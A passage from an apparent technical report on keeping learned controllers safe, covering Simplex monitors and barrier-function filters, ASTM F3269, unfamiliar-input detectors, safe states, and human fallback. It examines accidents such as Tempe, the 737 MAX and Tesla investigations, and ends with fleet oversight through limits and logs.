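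For the braking vehicle, h can be the distance left after stopping, d − vT − v²/(2a). At 10 m/s, with the 0.1-second delay and γ = 1 per second, the condition limits acceleration to (h − 10)/2.1. Suppose the learned controller tries to speed up at 1 m/s² when it should be braking.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 m | 20 m | +4.8 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² |
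| 21 m | 10 m | 0 | 0 |
| 16 m | 5 m | −2.4 m/s² | −2.4 m/s² |
| 11 m | 0 | −4.8 m/s² | −4.8 m/s² |

Each row is for a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, although in practice the filter would already have slowed it. A Simplex monitor would let the vehicle accelerate until it was almost too late, then brake as hard as possible. A filter with γ = 5 comes closer to that behaviour because it would allow some acceleration until 13 metres.

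Researchers differ on which design is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter (rapid back-and-forth changes in the command) with switching designs and say that filters avoid it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chatter as a drawback of filters. Both may be right, because a filter that is smooth in theory can still chatter when it runs at fixed intervals on noisy readings. Jäger and colleagues see the weakness of Simplex as limiting the learned controller to the part of the recoverable set that engineers have certified. They enlarge the certified region by letting a mobile robot choose between several fallback controllers.

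### Tests on aircraft and robots

In September 2024, pilots tested a barrier-function filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter was altering commands from a pilot rather than a neural network. The mathematics is the same for both, but a network may fail in ways the pilots did not try.

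The robot results are more mixed. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot policy trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations behaved safely only 41% of the time. When the paper's barrier-type filter stepped in, it changed commands 45% less than a comparison filter did.

*Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy designed for edge hardware. On one mission, the drone succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts without a safety shield and in 19 or 20 of 36 with one. Across all missions, it succeeded in 94 of 180 attempts with the shield. The shield's barrier rule was active for an average of about 13 seconds per attempt, so the shield controlled a fair part of the flight. A manufacturer with results like these needs a better policy as well as a good shield.

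The filter can be small enough to run on board. *ORN-CBF* (2025) reports a filter that ran 200 times a second on a ground robot's own computer and did better than conventional predictive controllers in ten runs per method. For a small quadcopter, however, the calculations ran on a separate computer. This filter is itself a trained network, so someone has to establish that its outputs are right.

### The standard for aircraft

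ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns the Simplex idea into requirements. ASTM, a standards body, wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The standard requires a monitor, a switch, one or more fallback functions, and an "input manager" that checks sensor data before the other components use it.

The designer sets an outer bound that the aircraft must never cross and an inner threshold at which the monitor switches to the fallback. The gap between them has to leave time for everything from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The system covers only conditions in which some monitor can detect the problem and some fallback function can correct it. The designer must ensure that nobody uses the system in other conditions. For example, if a drone's monitor can detect a mast in freezing rain but its emergency climb doesn't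 work with ice on the wings, freezing rain is not covered.

ASTM also advises designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and not to use the architecture to make up for a poor controller. A person may serve as the fallback, but the timing requirement then has to include the person's delay, which increases the distance in the vehicle example from 11 metres to 35.

Auto GCAS shows how much false alarms matter. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot later told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

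The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These counts are the best evidence that an automatic fallback can save lives in service, although the system corrects a human pilot rather than a machine-learning controller.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

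A monitor that checks speed and distance can't detect whether the scene resembles anything in the network's training data. Some detectors check whether the system is within its operating limits, the conditions under which the controller is designed and approved to work. A car approved only for motorways in clear daylight could use satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to check for fog. The National Academies point out that a detector that uses a learned model to recognise fog will also make errors.

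Other detectors compare the input with the training data. A common method takes the numbers that the network computes internally from an image, its features, and measures how far they lie from their average in training:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features for the new image, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ measures how much the features vary and how they vary together. If D exceeds a threshold, the detector reports an unfamiliar input. With 64 features, the matrix Σ⁻¹ has 4,096 entries and takes up about 16 kilobytes, which fits on almost any processor. Another method is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Five networks that each need 40 milliseconds would take 200 milliseconds on a single chip, four times the loop period of the driving-assistance example.

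A detector can also learn to reconstruct normal data and raise an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. Ranjbar and colleagues describe INDRA, which uses this method to check a car's internal messages for intrusions. It caught over 80% of many types of attack, with a false-alarm rate under 1%. A later design, TENET, has 94.6% fewer parameters and missed about a third fewer attacks.

Even these rates would produce too many false alarms for a camera. A system that processes 20 images a second with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises 720 false alarms an hour. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 80% of those, about one alarm in 126 is genuine. Camera images also vary far more than message traffic, so a camera detector may not reach these rates.

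A more basic cause of the misses is that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, according to the National Academies. If every training image showed a dry road, the network may have learned nothing about how water changes the surface. A flooded road can then produce almost the same features as a dry one, and the detector reports the scene as familiar. More varied training data helps, but nobody can guarantee that it covers every way a new scene might differ.

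A mild response makes false alarms easier to tolerate. The National Academies give the example of a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down and move closer, which may allow it to recognise the object. Easing off for a second at each false alarm would be irritating, but braking hard each time would be dangerous.

### When stopping is not safe

ASTM defines a safe state as a condition in which the larger system, such as an aircraft, is within acceptable limits. This definition doesn't cover whether the machine can stay in that condition, which is the difficult part. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that no response is safe for every robot, and that the right response may be a "minimum-risk transition" that depends on the task.

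Many machines have an emergency stop, a button that halts them quickly whatever the controller is doing. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, allows two kinds. One cuts the power immediately, and the other cuts it after bringing the machine to rest. A balancing robot needs the second kind so that it can sit down before its motors lose power.

Whether it has time to do so depends on its speed as well as its lean. In the simplest model, a robot can recover without taking a step if

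x + v√(l/g) ≤ f

where x is how far its weight is in front of the ankle, v is how fast the weight is moving forward, l is its height, g is the acceleration of gravity and f is the distance from ankle to toe. Suppose l is one metre, f is 10 centimetres and the weight is 2 centimetres in front of the ankle. At 0.2 m/s the left-hand side is 8.4 centimetres, and the robot can still steady itself and sit. At 0.3 m/s it is 11.6 centimetres, and the robot has to step or fall. If a leg motor has failed, there may be no safe state within reach, and the only protection is to keep people out of the area.

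A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so in designs that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the fallback controller flies it to a circle where it can keep turning without hitting anything. But if a drone has 20 minutes of battery left and needs five to land, it can circle safely for only 15 minutes, and somebody has to decide where to land it before then. An Auto GCAS recovery is even shorter, because it ends as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain and the pilot has to take over again.

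A minimal-risk manoeuvre is an automatic action that brings a vehicle to the least dangerous condition it can reach. One example is the stop that UN Regulation 157 requires when a driver ignores a takeover request. But a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. Suppose the driver behind is travelling at 30 m/s, recognises the stationary car from 150 metres away and takes 2.5 seconds to start braking. On a dry road, slowing at 8 m/s², that driver needs 131 metres and stops in time. On a wet road, slowing at 5 m/s², the driver needs 165 metres and hits the car unless there is room to steer around it.

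Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in the lane. If there is a suitable place 400 metres ahead, the car can reach it in 27 seconds at 15 m/s. But it must detect the lane markings and other traffic throughout, and its perception system may be the part that has failed. A better safe state therefore often requires a more capable fallback controller, which is harder to prove correct.

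Moving can also be the wrong choice. Pulling over is sensible for a car with a fault, but it can injure a person trapped underneath. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then tried to pull over and dragged the person about 20 feet.

Suppose an insulin pump loses its glucose sensor at night. If it stops delivering insulin, the wearer's glucose rises, and several hours without insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. If it continues, glucose may fall too low. Several pumps fall back on a preset background rate, but the wearer may need less than that after exercise.

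In the invented example below, the preset rate is 0.8 units of insulin an hour, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. The table shows how fast glucose changes, in mg/dL per hour, ignoring the delay before insulin acts.

| Insulin the wearer needs | Pump stops | Preset rate | Half the preset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 units/hour | +12 | −20 | −4 |
| 0.5 units/hour | +20 | −12 | +4 |
| 0.8 units/hour | +32 | 0 | +16 |

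Starting at 110 mg/dL, glucose at the preset rate falls to 70 after two hours in the worst case. If the pump stops, glucose rises to 180 after about 2.2 hours in the worst case. At half the preset rate, glucose stays between those values for more than four hours in all three cases. Half the rate is the best compromise here, but it is not safe until morning for everyone. It gives the pump hours to wake someone, where a failing controller might have left minutes.

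### Should a person be part of the real-time fallback?

These examples suggest taking people out of real-time fallback altogether. Software would bring the machine to a safe state, and people would set the limits beforehand and decide what happens afterwards. The strongest argument for this is speed, since training cannot reduce a driver's 35 metres to 11. Using software also removes the risk that the person responsible for fallback is asleep or out of practice. An engineer can check a braking rule line by line, which is impossible for an operator's response to the first emergency in ten years.

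Bansal and colleagues offer some experimental support. In a driving simulator, they made a learned driving system fail to detect a stationary obstacle in its lane. The system crashed in all ten runs without an automatic safety layer, but in none when the layer was there to brake for the obstacle.

One objection to monitors is that they often share sensors and assumptions with the controllers they check. In that experiment, the learned system and the safety layer both used the car's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Bansal and colleagues assumed that no sensor fails and that obstacles don't move. On Nesti and colleagues' board, a failure of the single chip could disable both controllers. If an insulin pump's glucose sensor reads too high, the controller gives too much insulin, and a monitor that relies on the same sensor does not detect low glucose. *Towards Trustworthy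 Embodied Intelligence* notes that supposedly redundant parts may also share software, communication, calibration or power.

Bansal and colleagues also prove a version of this objection. They represent the software as a chain of functions along which faults can spread. If the safety layer and the learned obstacle detector both depend on the same earlier stage, a fault in that stage can disable both, and the guarantee no longer holds.

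Designers usually respond by making the monitor as different as possible from the controller. ASTM's standard allows several monitors that use dissimilar methods and inputs. The safety layer in the driving experiment uses geometry instead of a trained network. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, it is certain to detect a tyre 30 centimetres high only within 10 metres. By the braking formula, the car must then drive at no more than 34 km/h to be sure of stopping for such a tyre.

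A monitor that is independent of the learned system can also be overcautious. When the missed obstacle stood in the neighbouring lane, the independent safety layer braked so readily that the car completed only one run in ten. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection, which their proof permits because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. The car then completed seven runs in ten, but the safety layer now relied on the lane markings being right. Different designs can also share a mistaken requirement, as when two teams both assume the car can always brake at 5 m/s².

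Diverse design therefore only partly resolves the objection, and a person can help with some of what remains. A driver doesn't depend on the LiDAR and may see a vehicle that the car has missed, as in some of Wang and Zhou's clips. People should be able to step in whenever they notice a problem, but the machine should act without waiting for them to do so.

Existing systems combine automatic intervention with human oversight. Auto GCAS starts its manoeuvre without the pilot's permission, but the pilot can interrupt it, start it by hand or switch the system off. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) sets out safety conditions for flight tests of a neural-network controller. In these tests, an automatic system is responsible for avoiding collisions, while a human safety pilot watches throughout, ready to take control at any time.

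## Accidents in which the human fallback failed

The safety pilot in those flight tests backs up software that can already avoid a collision. In most of the accidents below, by contrast, the machine could not reliably make itself safe, and its maker relied on a person to step in. Identifying which step toward a correct intervention failed is more useful than citing "human error", which describes nearly all of these accidents but explains very little.

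| What broke | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| No time | Even an alert, well-informed person with a good control would have been too late |
| No information | Nothing the person could see, hear or feel revealed the problem |
| No attention | A sign was there, but the person missed it |
| Wrong understanding | The person noticed the sign but misjudged the fault or the remedy |
| No working control | The person knew what to do but had no control that could do it |
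| No authority | The person could have acted but lacked permission, or did not know who had the final say |

An accident can belong in several rows. It belongs in a row if the harm would probably not have happened had that step worked and everything else stayed the same.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The timeline below comes from the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

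| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle, outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | LiDAR reports an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes the label to a stationary vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will drive along the next lane | Looking down |
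| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the label to a stationary bicycle | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the "bicycle" will ride along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reports an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle fully in its path, can no longer steer around it, and holds off braking for one second without an alert | Looking down |
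| 1.0 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Plans a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | | Hits the pedestrian at 63 km/h |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system tracked the pedestrian for over five seconds without detecting that she was crossing. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people do this, because it trained its operators to watch for them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

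Uber's engineers had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and the system braked hard only if doing so would prevent a collision. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was travelling at 19.3 m/s, roughly 22 metres from the pedestrian. It needed 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s², so the software treated the crash as unavoidable. But police tests showed that the SUV could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road and stop in 21 metres. By this rough calculation, immediate full braking would have stopped it just short of the pedestrian. With a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 22 km/h instead of 63.

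Uber added the one-second pause because it worried about false alarms, and it expected the operator to take over during that second. No operator who waited for the machine to reveal the problem could have taken over in time, because when the pause began, full braking could prevent the collision for only about another tenth of a second.

However, the operator was supposed to act without waiting for the machine. Investigators found nothing that would have blocked her view, and the street lighting was good enough to see the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond. It calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the last bend would have stopped the SUV in time. That figure looks cautious, because the SUV was 74 metres away when it left the bend and needed 21 to stop, which leaves about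 2.7 seconds before full braking had to begin. An operator with a foot hovering over the brake, as Uber's procedure required, could probably have braked in time.

She was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her around that time. She was looking down for 34% of the time that the SUV was moving on public roads. On her previous pass along the same stretch, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

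In the Tempe crash, therefore, the operator was not paying attention, and the automated system left no time to recover from that lapse. Uber had removed safeguards that could have compensated. Five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one. It also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming ideal sensors. With its emergency braking active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three.

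Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Nobody had reported the operator in this accident, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings.

### The 737 MAX and the pilot who responds at once

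The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX was conventional software, with no machine learning. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, and a single faulty sensor could set it off. If a pilot countered the push with the trim switches on the control wheel and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed again five seconds later.

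According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted push and correct it immediately, an assumption that US certification guidance allowed. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and this rating determined how strict the safety requirements were. A US House committee reported in 2020 that "immediately" had meant four seconds. In a Boeing simulator test years before the crashes, one test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic.

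Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controls. A faulty sensor also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ. The tests included neither the shaking nor the alerts, so they did not show how pilots would respond to several problems at once, as the crews in service had to.

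Three crews met the fault, and each responded differently:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew countered several pushes, then switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS. The captain switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. They landed safely.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, a new crew fought more than 20 pushes in six minutes, or about one every 18 seconds. They did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people on board died.
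- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the nose was still heavy, and they had to keep pulling to hold it up. About half a minute before impact the electric trim was evidently on again, MCAS pushed once more, and all 157 people on board died.

Both crews that crashed were paying attention. The Lion Air crew had the same switches as the crew that landed, so their failure is best classed as a misunderstanding of the problem, caused by too many alarms. The Ethiopian crew seem to have found the right remedy, but it left them holding the nose up by force, so their accident is closer to a case of a control that did not work well enough.

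The NTSB chairman said that neither crew had reacted as Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assumed. The board recommended that Boeing reassess such hazards, taking into account every alert that could accompany them, and that the FAA develop better methods of testing assumptions about pilots. Makers of learned controllers make the same kind of assumption when they write "the operator will intervene" in a hazard analysis, usually about operators who are less well trained than pilots.

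### A radiotherapy machine and a mid-air collision

The Therac-25 accidents, the best-known investigated case from medicine, also long predate learned controllers. This computer-controlled radiotherapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, corrected a setting so quickly that the software missed part of the change. The machine then delivered around a hundred times the prescribed dose in less than a second.

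The screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to minor faults and pressed the key to continue. The patient, alone in a shielded room, had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up when the second dose hit. The room had a camera and an intercom, but that day the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient died five months later.

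Nobody had time to interrupt the first dose. The second resulted from a lack of information, and a working intercom would probably have prevented it, but a larger stop button would not have helped in either case.

An example of unclear authority is the July 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people. An air traffic controller told a Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their automatic collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the system on the other aircraft told its crew to descend. The Russian crew received both instructions in time and followed the controller. German investigators found that the rules on which instruction took precedence were incomplete and partly contradictory.

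### Tesla under investigation

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates both individual crashes and possible defects in whole models. Between 2016 and June 2026, it opened nearly 50 special investigations of individual Tesla crashes linked to driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Its largest defect investigation covered Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver assistance. The agency closed that investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes and sorting 467 of them into three groups.

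| Type of crash | Number | Step that broke |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 | Mostly attention |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off the steering assistance without meaning to | 111 | Understanding of who was steering |
| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 | Unclear |

The last column is an interpretation, not the agency's finding. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit a product that drivers could use so freely. The agency reviewed only crashes it knew about, so its figures give no crash rate per mile and cannot show whether driving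 with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it.

The NTSB had reached similar conclusions from individual crashes. It listed driver inattention and overreliance among the probable causes of two Tesla crashes, in Williston, Florida (2016) and Culver City, California (2018). After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to improve how they detect whether drivers are engaged. The NTSB can only make recommendations, whereas NHTSA can order a recall.

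Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks on the driver. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, partly because cars that had received it had crashed. Owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, which is hard to defend in a remedy meant for inattentive drivers.

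Tesla's later system, Full Self-Driving, relies on neural networks for much more of the driving but still requires the driver to supervise. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating about 2.4 million cars with the system after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later, it opened a second investigation, of 2.88 million cars, into traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua dispatch from that month, reports that the agency was reviewing 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

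Such violations are harder for a supervisor to handle than a hazard that stays in view. If a car waiting at a red light suddenly pulls away at 2 m/s², it is four metres into the junction after two seconds. The driver, who had nothing to correct while the car was stationary, has less time to respond than the average driver needed in the takeover experiments.

The agency opened further cases in 2026, including one on the June crash into a house in Texas, in which the driver overrode the assistance with the accelerator. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver had told sheriff's deputies that driver assistance was in use. The case does not fit any row of the classification, which covers interventions that came too late or not at all, because the driver's intervention caused the harm.

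Another inquiry concerns Tesla's Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals that a passenger could use to take over. Tesla began commercial service with Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice dated the same day, opens a review of how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards. The missing pedals would count as a failure of human oversight only if Tesla relied on the passenger to brake. Otherwise, the automatic system and any remote staff have to do all the driving.

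### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In San Francisco, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market. According to Waymo, nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

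Waymo has remote staff who can help a car in difficulty, but the DMV's stated reasons concern what the cars did and do not point to a mistake by those staff. A remote worker can prevent such an event only if someone or something alerts them before the car reaches the closure. If the car mistakes the closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts it to request help. The alert must also come early, because at 65 miles per hour the car covers 290 metres in the ten seconds that a person might need to look at the video and answer.

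The better-documented failure was in after-the-fact oversight. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and a nationwide pause, and Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the DMV on "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the corrective actions. Waymo had months to learn from the May incidents, so loop periods and reaction times do not explain the recurrence. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

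Waymo's overall record is good. The company calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The independent IIHS study also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

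These figures do not contradict the DMV, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have one dangerous weakness that a regulator is right to act on. The incidents on Route 101 caused no crash, so they would not appear in a crash count however often they happened. Waymo only began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that the software keeps changing, so older miles are weaker evidence about the current cars.

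### Who was held responsible

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. The operator bears the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, before applying it to self-driving cars.

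Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. No one who had approved the braking rule, disabled Volvo's system or removed the second operator faced charges.

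The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed several contributing causes, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The board does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

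The term fits less well given how much control the operator had. She had a working brake, a clear view and enough time. Her training lasted at least three weeks and included practice with pedestrians stepping into the road, and she had driven the route 73 times under automation. Uber's rules banned phones. A trained, paid monitor takes on duties that other road users depend on. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, her best defence would be that the monotony of the job undermined her self-control. But according to the streaming records, the programme began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the SUV reached a public road, so boredom on that trip cannot explain the streaming, although a habit formed on dozens of uneventful trips might.

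In its report, the board describes the operator's long look down earlier in the trip as deliberate distraction, and her distraction before the crash as a typical effect of complacency. These descriptions are compatible. An operator who stops watching is at fault, but Uber should also have expected that some would stop, since it had already caught 18 using phones.

The mistake in Tempe was therefore how responsibility was divided, more than holding the operator responsible at all. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, but so would Volvo's braking in most of the simulations. Criminal courts are poorly suited to dividing responsibility because they judge only the defendants whom prosecutors charge.

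Civil juries can divide responsibility for a crash between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025, a jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with a foot on the accelerator. The jury held the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

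Boeing also agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors tried only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, who was acquitted. The company bore most of the formal consequences, although some early commentary had blamed the dead pilots.

In California, the DMV acted against Waymo's permit. With no driver in the car, there was no obvious person to blame, and the company itself had to answer for how its cars behaved. That could change if companies start describing remote staff as the people in control. A remote worker who is responsible for 20 cars and gets an alert from one of them two seconds before a collision would have far less control than the operator in Tempe had.

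## Oversight through operating limits, logs and updates

Even if an alert reaches a remote worker too late to prevent a collision, the company can limit beforehand where its cars drive and how fast, and revise those limits after every incident. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on medical devices, recommends a similar approach for an eye-surgery robot. Where immediate human control would make surgery less safe, the chapter advises continuous oversight and periodic reviews of patient outcomes.

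### What people can still decide

| Decision | Example for a delivery robot | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Only pavements at least 1.5 metres wide | Something has to detect when the condition no longer holds |
| Range of commands | Top speed of 2 m/s | A low limit makes the robot less useful all the time |
| Monitor threshold | Brake when an obstacle is 1.2 metres away | A cautious threshold causes needless stops |
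| Model version | Release version 14 after testing | It may make errors that version 13 did not |
| Withdrawal | Keep every robot in the depot | Customers lose the service |

Several people may share one of these decisions. Diabeloop's DBLG2, a phone app that controls an insulin pump, lets users set a glucose target between 100 and 130 mg/dL, according to clearance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025). The maker chose that range and the FDA reviewed it. The app's conditions of use exclude anyone who takes less than 8 units of insulin a day or cannot notice alarms. CamAPS FX allows targets from 80 to 198 mg/dL, which leaves more to the user's judgement.

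Withdrawing a controller requires a safe state to fall back on, just as an emergency stop does. If the phone running CamAPS FX fails, the insulin pump returns to its preset rate within 30 minutes. If the maker withdrew the app, users would be left on that rate, and nothing would automatically cut their insulin when their glucose fell.

### From one collision to a thousand robots

In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 delivery robots with the limits in the table. The monitor's threshold of 1.2 metres assumes that a robot at 2 m/s starts braking after 0.1 seconds and slows at 2 m/s². On a wet October morning, a robot hits a bollard at 1.4 m/s.

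1. The impact triggers a recording, which the robot sends to the company.
2. An engineer finds that the monitor braked at the right distance, but the robot slowed at only 1 m/s². The camera shows wet leaves.
3. The engineer searches the fleet's records and finds 40 more stops with weak braking, all in wet weather and none with a collision.
4. The team compares remedies. If the monitor always assumed 1 m/s², it would brake at 2.2 metres, and robots would keep stopping on crowded pavements. With a wet-weather speed limit of 1.4 m/s, a robot can stop within 1.12 metres even on leaves, but a ten-minute trip takes 14 minutes. The team chooses the speed limit.
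5. It tests the limit in simulation on all 41 recordings, then on ten robots for a day.
6. It sends the limit to the whole fleet. By the next morning 940 robots have confirmed it. The other 60 were offline and have to stay in the depot until they confirm it too.
7. Two weeks later, the engineer checks whether wet-weather stops now end in time and whether slower robots cause new problems, such as blocking road crossings.

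The team might have dismissed the collision as a freak event if it had not run the search in the third step. It knows that 60 robots still have the old limit only because of the confirmations in the sixth step.

A channel that can lower a limit on every robot can also raise it, so an attacker or a typing error could do a lot of damage. The robots should accept only changes that carry the company's digital signature, and should refuse any speed limit above 2 m/s, even a signed one.

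### What a log must hold

To reconstruct a failure, an investigator needs seven kinds of record.

| Record | What the investigator cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs to the model | Whether the sensor or the model was wrong |
| Command, and the actuator's confirmation | Whether the machine carried out the command |
| Model version and settings | Which network to test |
| Operating mode | Whether a person or the controller was in charge |
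| State of the monitor and fallback controller | Whether the monitor blocked or replaced the command |
| Alerts | Whether the person had a warning |
| Human actions | Whether and when the person responded |

A network with fixed weights produces essentially the same command from the same inputs, so engineers can reproduce a failure by rerunning the network on the logged inputs. If the network keeps state from earlier inputs, the log also has to include that state.

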